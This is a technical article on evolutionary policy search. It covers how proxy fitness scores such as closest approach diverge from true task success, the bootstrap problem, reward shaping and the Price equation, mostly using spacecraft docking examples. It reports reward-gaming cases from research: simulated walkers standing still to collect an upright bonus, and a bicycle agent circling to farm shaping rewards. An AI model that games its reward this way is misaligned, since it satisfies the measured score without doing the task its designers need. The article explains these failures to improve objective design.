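# Proxy Objectives and True Task Success in Evolutionary Policy Search

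## Evolving a policy: success, fitness and proxy

Evolutionary policy search is a family of methods for designing controllers. A program generates many variants of a controller, runs each one in a simulator, scores the results and builds new variants from those that scored well. Researchers have used it to make simulated robots walk, play video games and tune control laws for spacecraft. It needs only one score per attempt, with no examples of good behaviour or derivatives of the simulator, so the results depend heavily on what that score measures. On a hard task, tens of thousands of attempts may pass without a success, so designers usually use a proxy, which scores something easier to achieve, such as how near the controller came to its goal. A proxy score can improve for thousands of generations without any controller completing the task.

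The controller's policy is its rule for turning what it senses into actions. In the notation of *SMC-ES* (2026), a work on formally verified control, a policy is a map $\pi_\theta : X \to U$ from states to actions, where $\theta$ is the list of parameters that determine it. If the policy is a neural network, $\theta$ holds the connection weights. Networks are the most common choice, but *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (Matteini, 2018) also lists executable programs and finite state machines, which a person can read. An episode is one simulated attempt at the task, ending at a time limit or some terminating event.

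The docking task in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2024) illustrates this. A simulated 12 kg spacecraft has to dock with a passive one. Every simulated second, the policy receives the craft's position, velocity and speed, and the speed limit at its current distance, and returns a thrust along each of three axes. Each episode starts 100 to 150 m from the target in a random direction. Coming within 10 m of the target counts as docking if the craft is moving at 0.2 m/s or less, and as a crash otherwise. The episode ends when the craft docks, crashes or strays beyond 800 m, or after 2,000 steps. Hamilton and colleagues trained their policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy using rewards collected during the episode, but the task suits evolutionary search just as well.

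### The evolutionary loop

Every version of the search repeatedly varies the policies, evaluates them and selects among them. One of the simplest versions is the genetic algorithm that Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) ran on Atari games in *Deep Neuroevolution*. It keeps a population of $N$ parameter vectors ($N = 1000$ in the Atari runs), and each generation goes as follows.

1. Run every policy for a full episode and record its score.
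2. Keep the top $T$ policies as parents and discard the rest.
3. Fill $N-1$ places in the next generation. For each place, pick a parent at random and add Gaussian noise to its parameters: $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$.
4. Copy the best policy into the last place unchanged.

A mediocre policy can rank first after one lucky episode, so Such and colleagues ran the ten best for 30 more episodes before deciding which to preserve. With this simple method they evolved networks of over four million parameters that played roughly as well as those from the leading reinforcement-learning methods of the time.

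An evolution strategy (ES), in its modern form, keeps one parameter vector instead of a population of survivors. It draws $N$ random perturbations $\epsilon_i$, scores the policy at each $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, and then moves $\theta$ by an average of all the perturbations, weighted by how well each one did. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, use this update:

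$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{w_1\epsilon_1 + w_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + w_N\epsilon_N}{N}, \qquad w_i = \frac{F_i - m}{s}.$$

Here $F_i$ is the score of perturbation $i$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ scores, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The weight $w_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which a score lies above or below the mean. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) describes a version that applies the perturbation once, at the start of the episode, so a single score for the whole episode is enough. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead add noise to the action at every step. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied ES to neural-network policies for simulated robots and Atari games. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025)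 extended it to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbations per step.

For example, suppose four perturbed docking policies come within 90, 70, 60 and 40 m of the target at their closest point in the episode, and each score is minus that distance. The mean score is −65 and the standard deviation about 18, so the weights are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. The update moves the parameters towards the perturbation that produced the 40 m approach and away from the one that produced the 90 m approach, each with five times the weight of either middle one. If all four craft had stayed 300 m farther out, the weights and the update would have been the same. The genetic algorithm's cut-off uses only the order of the scores, so its selection would not have changed either. Whether any craft docked affects neither method unless the score includes it.

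Dailey and colleagues saw a consequence of this dependence on differences when they fine-tuned language models with ES. The parent kept improving even during long stretches in which every perturbed copy scored worse than it did. Some copies were still worse than others, and the differences in their scores pointed in a useful direction. This is consistent with the condition for progress given by Salimans and colleagues, that some members of the population do better than others. ES needs a spread of scores, but it does not need any offspring to beat the parent.

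### Success as fitness, and the bootstrap problem

Fitness is the score that selection acts on, whatever it measures. True task success is a yes-or-no test of whether the task was done, and a policy's success rate is the share of its episodes that pass. A proxy is a measure used as fitness in place of true task success.

A designer can use success itself as the fitness function. Matteini calls a score that records only success or failure an aggregate fitness function, and says this type requires the least prior knowledge of how to solve the task. It also cannot diverge from task success, at least within the simulator. However, it does not rank failures. A craft that reaches the 10 m line at 0.21 m/s and one that strays past 800 m both score zero.

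If every policy in the first population fails, they all have the same score, which gives no basis for selection. *Overcoming the bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics using behavioral diversity* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2009) describes this as one of the main challenges of evolving robot controllers, and it is still called the bootstrap problem. In a genetic algorithm, the "top" $T$ policies become an arbitrary pick among ties, so the population drifts. In an ES, every $F_i$ equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula for $w_i$ gives zero divided by zero. Any sensible implementation then treats the weights as zero and leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

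How long might this last? Suppose that one random policy in a million docks. The chance that $n$ independent random policies include no success is $(1-10^{-6})^n$. For 75,000 evaluations, which is a population of 1,000 over 75 generations, that comes to $e^{-0.075}$, or about 93%. An even chance of one success takes some 693,000 evaluations, and a 95% chance takes about three million. At up to 2,000 steps per docking episode, three million episodes could mean six billion simulated steps, all to obtain the first score that differs from the rest. (The sum treats every policy as a fresh draw. Mutants of a failed policy resemble their parent, so a real search could do somewhat better or worse.)

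When the first success occurs among 30 perturbations, the update gives the successful perturbation a weight of $\sqrt{29}$, about 5.4, and each of the other 29 a weight of about −0.19. A single episode then largely determines the step, even though its success may be partly due to an easy starting position.

The same problem occurs outside evolution. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find paths through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model produced no correct paths at the outset, and none of the four reinforcement-learning methods they tried changed that, although three of the four addressed this kind of difficulty. On a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods worked. Two of the methods gave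 credit for intermediate steps, but they estimated that credit from how often attempts continued from a given step succeeded, so they could give none when every attempt failed.

A score can also look flat because of where the search samples. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, searched for docking controllers that come with a mathematical certificate of safety and of docking time. One of their methods was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its perturbations. Its first steps were so wide that nearly every new design failed certification, which made the score look flat, and the typical run stopped after 56 of its 534 permitted proposals. With the initial step cut to a hundredth and a better restart scheme, the method used its full allowance and lowered the median certified docking time from 182 to 121 steps. The bootstrap problem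 therefore depends on the starting point as well as the task and the score, and a search can sometimes escape it by starting closer to something that works.

More often the designer changes the score. In reinforcement learning the usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to the rare final one. Hamilton and colleagues give their docking policy +1 for success and −1 for a crash, with small penalties for fuel, time and speeding. They also reward it at each step for getting closer. Over an approach from 150 m to 10 m, these distance rewards add up to about 1.16, slightly more than the reward for docking. An evolutionary search that uses distance as its fitness drops the success term altogether.

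### Misspecified and deceptive proxies

Closest approach lets selection distinguish between policies from the first generation, because some random policies always come nearer than others. But it ignores speed. A craft that crosses the 10 m line at 5 m/s scores as well as any craft that docks, even though it has crashed. Closest approach is therefore a misspecified proxy for docking, because a policy can reach the best score without doing the task. Once the search has found such a policy, more generations will not help, because slowing the craft down cannot improve the score.

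The walking robots in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* came close to this. The reward combined speed towards a destination with a bonus for staying upright, minus several penalties. On four of five simulated bodies, an ES earned more reward than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but its robots covered much less ground. Most of them settled into a posture that let them stand still and collect the bonus. Nobody showed that standing still earns the highest possible reward, so the reward may not be misspecified in the strict sense, but it still ranked standing robots above walking ones. Rewarding speed alone produced good gaits for three of the bodies, while the other two, an ant and a humanoid, also needed some of the extra terms at different weights.

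For docking, the obvious repair is to include speed in the score. A policy would lose one point for each metre beyond 10 m at the end of the episode and 1,000 points for each m/s above 0.2. Only a docked craft can then score zero, the maximum, so the proxy is no longer misspecified, but it can still fail. Suppose the episode is shortened to 300 seconds, the craft starts 120 m out and there is no orbital drift. A craft that flies at a steady 0.2 m/s ends 60 m from the target and scores −50. One that flies at 0.37 m/s arrives in time but crashes, scoring −170. Selection favours the slower craft, even though it cannot arrive in time at its present speed and the faster one needs only to learn to brake. Each extra 0.01 m/s gains the slower craft 3 points for distance but loses it 10 for speed, and braking alone gains nothing, so the higher speed and the braking would have to appear together.

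A proxy of this second kind is deceptive because improving it leads the search away from policies that would succeed, even if only a successful policy can get the best score. The location of the maximum doesn't show whether a proxy is deceptive. If the penalty for speed falls from 1,000 to 100, the maximum stays in the same place, but the faster craft now scores better, −17 against −50, and the proxy is no longer deceptive. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) attribute deception to fitness functions that do not adequately reward the intermediate steps towards the best solution. They distinguish it from the bootstrap problem, in which there is no gradient to follow. The standard illustration of deception is a robot in a maze. *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (2010) notes that scoring the robot by its straight-line distance to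 the target traps the search in many local optima.

A similar problem has occurred in docking research that used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. In *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026), agents docked more than 95% of the time while the speed requirement was relaxed. Once contact speed counted, agents struggled even to reach the target, because the penalties they received near it interfered with learning to approach. Fixing a misspecified proxy by adding the missing condition may well make the proxy deceptive.

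Either fault can produce a run in which the proxy keeps improving over generations while success stays at zero. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports a milder case, in which a hand-shaped reward rose throughout training although the success rate peaked early, at 30 million steps. Jain and colleagues came closer to the full pattern when they ranked docking controllers by simulated cost alone. None of the 10,120 new designs from this search passed certification, whereas 515 passed when the same search reserved half its surviving places for certified designs. Certification required a proof rather than a successful flight, so some of the rejected controllers may still dock well.

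A zero is harder to dismiss when it measures true task success, but the two curves still don't show how close a policy is to succeeding. Suppose that over a thousand generations of a docking run, the best closest approach shrinks from 120 m to 11 m, but no craft docks. The leading policy may need only a small correction to dock, or it may be approaching the target at 3 m/s, which is too fast to dock.

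## Closest approach and other distance measures

A simulator can record how far a craft is from its goal at every step, but selection needs one score for the whole episode. Closest approach is one of several ways to reduce that record to a number. Let $d_t$ be the straight-line distance to the goal at step $t$ of an episode that runs from step 0 to step $T$. A designer could score the episode by any of these:

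- final distance: $d_T$
- closest approach: $\min_{0 \le t \le T} d_t$
- summed distance: $\sum_{t=0}^{T} d_t$
- path length around obstacles: $\ell(p_T)$, the length of the shortest route from the final position $p_T$ to the goal that avoids everything solid
- waypoints passed: the largest $k$ for which the policy reached the points $w_1, \dots, w_k$ in that order

A search would minimise any of the distances, but maximise the number of waypoints.

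Closest approach scores an episode by the policy's smallest distance to the target and ignores everything that happens afterward. A policy gets the same score whether it stops at that point, drifts away or hits the target at full speed. All five measures depend only on position, so they leave out speed, orientation and contact.

Final distance does penalize a craft for leaving the goal after reaching it, but it depends heavily on when the episode ends. A craft passing the goal as time runs out scores as well as one that has stopped there.

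Summed distance counts every step, so it favours policies that arrive early and stay. A fast approach with an overshoot can have the same total as a slower approach. The sum also depends on episode length. If a crash ends the episode, crashing early stops the sum from growing, so the designer has to add a penalty for the missing steps.

Straight-line distance ignores walls, so it measures progress poorly in mazes and dead ends. Path length accounts for walls, but the designer needs a map to compute it. In open space, the two distances are equal. Counting waypoints requires even more prior knowledge, because the designer must know a workable route. The count is also coarse, since all policies that pass three waypoints tie, however close some came to the fourth.

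### A fly-by and a braking craft

Consider two policies for the docking task, in which a craft must come within 10 m of the target at 0.2 m/s or less. Both craft start 120 m away, the episode lasts 200 seconds and there is no orbital drift. Suppose that a craft crossing the 10 m line too fast flies on instead of ending the episode with a crash.

The fly-by craft holds a steady 3 m/s. It passes 0.5 m from the target after 40 seconds and ends the episode 480 m beyond it. The braking craft starts at 0.95 m/s and slows at a constant rate. When the episode ends, it is 15 m from the target and closing at 0.1 m/s. Neither craft docks. For the waypoint score, suppose the designer wants the craft to come within 100, 75, 50 and 25 m of the target.

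| Score | Fly-by | Braking craft | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approach | 0.5 m | 15 m | fly-by |
| Final distance | 480 m | 15 m | braking craft |
| Summed distance, one reading per second | about 41,100 m | about 10,700 m | braking craft |
| Path length from the final position | 480 m | 15 m | braking craft |
| Waypoints passed | 4 | 4 | tie |

Only closest approach ranks the fly-by ahead of the braking craft, although the braking craft is much nearer to docking. If the braking craft coasted for another 50 seconds, it would cross the 10 m line at 0.1 m/s and dock. The fly-by craft would have to slow down by 2.8 m/s to dock. Hamilton and colleagues gave their 12 kg craft a maximum thrust of 1 N along each axis in some runs. Braking along one axis at that thrust would take 34 seconds and 54 m, so the policy would have to start braking about 64 m from the target.

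Suppose the search scores policies by closest approach, ignoring speed, and selects as a parent a fly-by that passes the target at 0.5 m and 3 m/s. An offspring that passes at 0.01 m and the same speed gains nearly all of the possible improvement in score, but it still fails because it is moving too fast to dock. Another offspring might slow to 2 m/s and still pass at 0.5 m. It has made progress towards docking, but it only ties with its parent. If braking makes it pass a few centimetres farther away, it scores worse.

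Even the small gain may be partly an artefact of the sampling interval. With one reading per second, a craft moving at 3 m/s covers 3 m between readings, so a true miss of 0.5 m can be recorded as anything from 0.5 m to 1.6 m. A policy could improve its score just by reaching the target half a second earlier or later.

The other scores rank the two craft correctly in this example partly because of the time limit. If the episode ended after 40 seconds, the fly-by craft would be 0.5 m from the target and the braking craft about 85 m away. Final distance and summed distance would then both favour the fly-by.

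### Manipulation and navigation tasks

Distance scores have caused similar trouble in robotics research, mostly with agents that learned by reinforcement learning. Several examples come from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. *Meta-World* (2019) gives the following reward for opening a drawer, where $o$ is the position of the handle, $t$ is where the handle should end up and $h$ is the position of the gripper:

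$$R = 5\,\big[\,L(\lVert t-o\rVert) + L(\lVert (o-h)\cdot\langle 3,3,1\rangle\rVert)\,\big].$$

The function $L$ rises towards 1 as the distance given to it shrinks (the formula here omits its tolerance settings). At each step, the arm can therefore earn up to five points for having the drawer open and up to five for having the gripper at the handle.

The gripper can only pull the drawer open from the inner side of the handle, but the second term does not depend on which side the gripper is on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, explain that this can make the gripper push against the handle from outside. The policy is then at a local optimum, because the gripper is already close to the handle and must move away from it to reach the inner side. The formula may help a little by weighting horizontal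 offsets three times as heavily as vertical ones, so that being just above the handle is penalized less than being the same distance to one side. Liu and colleagues instead rewarded the arm for following a generated video of the task, and their policy learned to lift the gripper, line it up with the inner side of the handle and lower it. They do not report how often the distance reward led to pushing.

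A distance measure can also lead the agent to the wrong object. In a cabinet task from *Reparameterized Policy Learning for Multimodal Trajectory Optimization* (2023), the agent succeeds when it fully opens the right-hand door, but its reward depends on reaching the nearest door handle, which typically draws it to the left-hand door.

Other tasks have conditions that no distance between two points can express. In *Chunking the Critic* (2025), a robot arm has to push a box to within 5 cm of a target position and within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of a target orientation. If the box is at the target position but facing the wrong way, the distance is zero and the attempt still fails. In the paper's Meta-World experiments, an episode succeeds only if the success condition holds at the final step. A policy that completes the task and then undoes it gets the best possible closest approach but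 fails.

Distance-based rewards can still work well after enough adjustment. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of reward functions that Meta-World's designers wrote. For the first set, they wrote one pick-and-place reward and removed steps from it to suit other tasks. For some of those tasks, optimising the reward would never have led to a high success rate. For the second set, they wrote mostly separate rewards and could add conditions to each one until a standard learning algorithm did well on the task. That algorithm reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. A designer can adjust rewards this way only if the changes affect the success rate, which stays at zero while every policy fails.

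Navigation research reports several of these measures side by side. In *Ask to Evolve*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on large language models on finding places and objects in simulated buildings. They recorded how often an agent ever entered the success region, how far from the goal it finished, and how often it stopped inside the region. The first measure is closest approach with a cut-off, and the last is the true success rate. One model, working without help or stored memories, came within the required 3 m of its destination in 68% of episodes and stopped there in 55%, so in 13% of episodes it reached the success region but did not stop there.

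In one episode recorded by Sheng and colleagues, the agent had to find a bookcase with diamond-shaped compartments. It identified the right bookcase and its controller reported that it had arrived, but it had stopped 0.73 m from the reference position, and the task required it to stop within 0.25 m. They report that in every failure they recorded, the agent found the correct target but stopped outside the permitted distance. Such an episode would get a nearly perfect final-distance score. The score has no jump at 0.25 m, so moving from 0.73 m to 0.24 m gains no more than moving from 5.73 m to 5.24 m.

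The published results that Sheng and colleagues collected also show that these measures can rank agents differently. On the task with the 3 m limit, RynnBrain-Nav-8B entered the success region more often than JanusVLN, 71.6% of the time against 65.2%, but JanusVLN succeeded more often, 60.5% against 58.6%. P2DNav finished farther from the goal on average than Uni-NaVid, 6.61 m against 5.58 m, but had the higher success rate, 50.0% against 47.0%. A few episodes that go badly wrong can add a lot to an average distance, while each lowers the number of successes by only one. The gaps in success rate are small enough that some could be noise. Still, a search that selected on either distance measure would have chosen the less successful agent of the pair.

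### Reward shaping and the telescoping sum

Reward shaping spreads a distance measure over the episode by rewarding the policy for progress at each step. This can create a new problem if the policy can collect the rewards repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point.

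Klassen's (2016) slides on the theory of shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a track that has four positions and a goal at the end. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns it 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can score more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

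The remedy is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. If a move back costs an extra 3 points, going forward and back loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general theorem. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

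$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that the added reward does not change which policies are optimal, a property called policy invariance. They also proved a converse: any change to the original reward other than this kind of addition or a rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

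The reason lies in the sum of the added rewards over an episode. The first few terms are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, and so on. These pairs cancel, so the sum telescopes to its two ends:

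$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged when episodes never end. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total from a given start.

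An evolutionary search usually scores episodes of finite length without discounting. Let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential be minus the distance, $\Phi(s_t) = -d_t$. The shaping total is then

$$d_0 - d_T,$$

the starting distance minus the final distance. The craft may have taken any route between those two points, but the total contains no trace of it. If every policy starts from the same place, adding up the step-by-step rewards ranks them exactly as final distance does.

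Closest approach fits the same form with one addition. It depends on the history of the episode, so it is not a function of the current position. The designer can include the smallest distance so far, $m_t = \min(m_{t-1}, d_t)$, as part of the state, beginning with $m_0 = d_0$. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the standard theory covers fixed potentials over an enlarged state of this kind. With $\Phi = -m_t$, the craft earns a reward only when it beats its own record, and loses nothing when it moves away. The total is

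$$d_0 - \min_{0\le t\le T} d_t,$$

the starting distance minus the closest approach. In the docking example, the fly-by craft earns 119.5 points and the braking craft 105. With final distance, the fly-by craft gets −360 and the braking craft still gets 105.

The distance reward that Hamilton and colleagues used for docking is also a difference in potential, with $\Phi = 2e^{-ad}$ and $a = \ln 2/100$. It has no factor $\gamma$, so it matches the theorem exactly only when $\gamma = 1$. The distance reward totals between −2 and 2 in any episode, while a separate penalty of 0.01 per step totals 20 points over a full episode of 2,000 steps. Under the task's original rules, the fly-by would end in a crash after 37 steps with an undiscounted total of about −1.4. A craft that braked and then waited at 15 m until the step limit would score below −19. An evolutionary search that ranked policies by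 this total would rank the crash higher because the time penalty outweighs any difference in the distance reward.

### The potential at the end of an episode

If episodes have a fixed end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish. It depends on where the craft finishes, which the policy controls. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives this as the reason shaping can change which policy is best in an episodic task. It credits the correction to Grześ (2017), who proposed setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) adds that this must also be done when an episode stops at a time limit.

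The correction restores policy invariance, but the total shaping reward then provides no guidance. With $\Phi(s_T) = 0$ and no discounting, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0) = d_0$, whatever the craft does. In the docking example, both craft finish with 120 points. The braking craft has gained about 105 points by the second-last reading, and the last step adds the other 15. The fly-by craft is at −357 points by then, and the last step adds 477.

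*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for any task that gives a reward only at the goal. Every finite episode that misses the goal has the same return, so the agent cannot use differences in return to estimate its distance to the goal, which in evolutionary search is the bootstrap problem.

If policies start at different distances, the result is worse than a tie, because selection then favors lucky starting positions. The total is $d_0$, so a craft that starts 150 m away outscores one that starts 100 m away. Giving every policy the same set of starts removes these differences but leaves the tie.

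The alternative is to keep the potential at the end of the episode and accept that the total is a proxy. The total can then rank the wrong policy higher, even with a reward for success. Suppose a policy docks in half its episodes and flies 480 m past the target in the other half. Docking ends the episode at the 10 m line and earns a bonus of 1 point. If shaping is based on final distance, a docking scores 111 points and a failure −360, for an average of −124.5. The braking policy never docks and averages 105. The bonus would have to exceed 460 points for the policy that sometimes docks to rank higher.

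Closest approach has a similar fault. A policy that docks every time scores 110 for its approach and 1 for docking, while the fly-by policy scores 119.5 because its craft continues to within 0.5 m of the target. The designer could fix this by treating all distances under 10 m as 10 m, or by raising the bonus above 9.5 points. Neither change would help a search in which nothing has docked yet. The fly-by would still beat the braking craft by 110 points to 105 with the first change, and by 119.5 to 105 with the second, because no policy would have earned the bonus.

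Discounting does not solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 2,000 steps, $\gamma^T$ is about two billionths, so the final distance has almost no weight in the total. In shorter episodes it has more weight, and the total can again rank a failing policy above a successful one.

A search that uses only episode totals therefore gets no guidance from shaping that preserves the best policies. It gets guidance only if the shaping leaves some potential in the total, which makes the total a proxy with the same weaknesses as the distance the potential came from. The cancellation happens however good the potential is, even when the potential is a learned model of progress, if the search adds up the changes in the model's estimate and the last step returns the potential to zero.

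### Learners that see every step

Many reinforcement-learning methods can use the individual rewards before they cancel. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for that step and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose all the estimates begin at zero, $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is minus the distance. A step from 120 m to 119 m earns 1 point, so the estimate for that action rises by $\alpha$. A step from 120 m to 121 m loses 1 point, and the estimate for that action falls by $\alpha$. The next time the agent is in that state, it prefers to approach. It has learned this from single steps, although every failed episode still has the same total.

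Experience can correct the preference as the reward at the end of the episode propagates back to earlier estimates. For an optimal policy, the shaped values equal the original values minus $\Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from every action in a state, so the best action does not change. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates include the potential.

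The benefit of shaping depends on details of the learner, such as its initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested an ideal potential, equal to the best total reward obtainable from each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. With initial estimates of zero, the agent learned the route quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. The theorem guarantees only that shaping does not change which policies are best, so shaping may not speed up learning.

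An evolutionary search that scores policies by total episode reward would gain nothing from even this ideal potential. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that when actions have predictable results, the shaped reward for a single step measures how much worse an action is than the best one, so a step-by-step learner needs to look only one step ahead. This information cancels out when a search adds up the rewards over an episode.

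Cipollone and colleagues found a way to maintain a preference for promising states without giving up the original goal. They train two learners at once. The first chooses the actions and receives shaping rewards whose potential does not drop to zero at the end of the episode. The second learns from the same steps using only the original reward, and it supplies the final policy. They proved that this policy converges to the optimum for the original task. The method works because the second learner can learn from actions it did not choose. In the genetic algorithm and the ES described earlier, each score counts only for the policy that earned it, so neither has an equivalent of the second learner.

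Evolution can still use shaping by searching for the potential instead of the policy. Sapora and colleagues used an ES to evolve a shaping term for a reinforcement-learning agent, optimizing directly for how efficiently the agent trained. The shaping rewards cancel completely over an episode, so they would not have changed any policy's total reward, but they helped the agent because it learned from individual steps. On a set of simulated control tasks, agents with an evolved shaping term needed less training than agents whose shaping came from the value estimates of a strong policy. Sapora and colleagues suggest that those value estimates are accurate only in states that a strong policy visits, whereas the evolved term also has to help a weak policy at the start of training.

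## What selection can do when every policy fails

Until some policy succeeds, an evolutionary search that uses only episode totals has to select on a proxy. The proxy determines which failed policies become parents, and this can raise, lower, or not change the chance of a success in the next generation. An equation from population genetics shows what the effect depends on.

### The Price equation

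George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes, but it holds for any measurable trait. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, write it with mean fitness on the left. Dividing by mean fitness gives

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait of policy $i$, $w_i$ is its fitness and $\Delta z_i$ is its children's average trait minus its own. Bars and $\mathrm{E}$ both stand for averages over the current population. The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by mean fitness, plus a term for changes between parent and child. The first term comes from selection and the second from mutation.

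A policy with twice the fitness has twice as many children, so the next generation's average of $z$ is $\mathrm{E}(w(z+\Delta z))/\bar w$. Since $\mathrm{E}(wz)$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\bar w\bar z$, subtracting the old average $\bar z$ leaves the two terms above.

The equation therefore holds only if $w$ is proportional to the number of children, and a raw score may not be. If a genetic algorithm breeds from the top 20 of 1,000 policies, $w$ is about 50 for each of the 20 and zero for the other 980, however close their scores were to those of the top 20.

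Mirmomeni and colleagues measured both terms in populations of 400 self-copying computer programs. They note that the terms often oppose each other, because selection favours a useful trait while most mutations damage it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models and describes it as a form of accounting. The equation attributes a past change to its causes but does not forecast a whole run, since the covariance can change after every update.

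### Success as the trait

Let the trait be success, so that $z_i$ is 1 for a policy that docks and 0 for one that doesn't. If every policy fails, $z_i$ is 0 for all of them. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the selection term is zero for any proxy, and success can enter the population only through mutation.

Selection still affects which policies get to mutate. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a child of policy $i$ succeeds. The parent has $z_i = 0$, so the expected change from parent to child is simply $q_i$, and the expected share of successes in the next generation is

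$$\frac{\mathrm{E}(wq)}{\bar w} = \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,q)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term, $\bar q$, is what the search would get by picking parents at random. The second is what the proxy contributes. If fitter policies tend to have a higher $q$, the covariance is positive and the proxy helps. If the covariance is zero, the proxy is useless, and if it is negative, the proxy does worse than picking parents at random. With a cut-off like the one above, the expression reduces to the average $q$ of the 20 parents.

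Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, used Price's result in this way for genetic algorithms. The trait there is the share of offspring whose fitness exceeds some threshold, but it can instead be the share that succeed at the true task. Altenberg also compares the search with random sampling. For true task success, the search does better only if $\bar q + \mathrm{Cov}(w,q)/\bar w$ is larger than the share of random policies that succeed.

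This condition concerns the offspring that parents produce, and fit parents may not produce fit offspring. In Altenberg's example, one design in the search space has high fitness and all others have the same low fitness. Once the search finds the fit design, selection multiplies it, but recombining it with other designs mostly produces low-fitness ones.

Selection on the proxy can change the population's average $q$ even though the proxy does not measure $q$. An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows how strongly training can alter a trait that the score ignores. They trained a language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer added to each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time,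 changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on the answers. The runs used the same reward rule and differed only in the association between correctness and following suggestions. The change calculated from the covariance came within 0.033 of the measured change.

A proxy's association with $q$ helps on some tasks but not others. In Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiments, success on smaller graphs was a good proxy for success on larger ones. Their model solved no ten-branch graphs when trained only on graphs of that size, but it solved about 65% of them after training only on graphs with five branches of five nodes.

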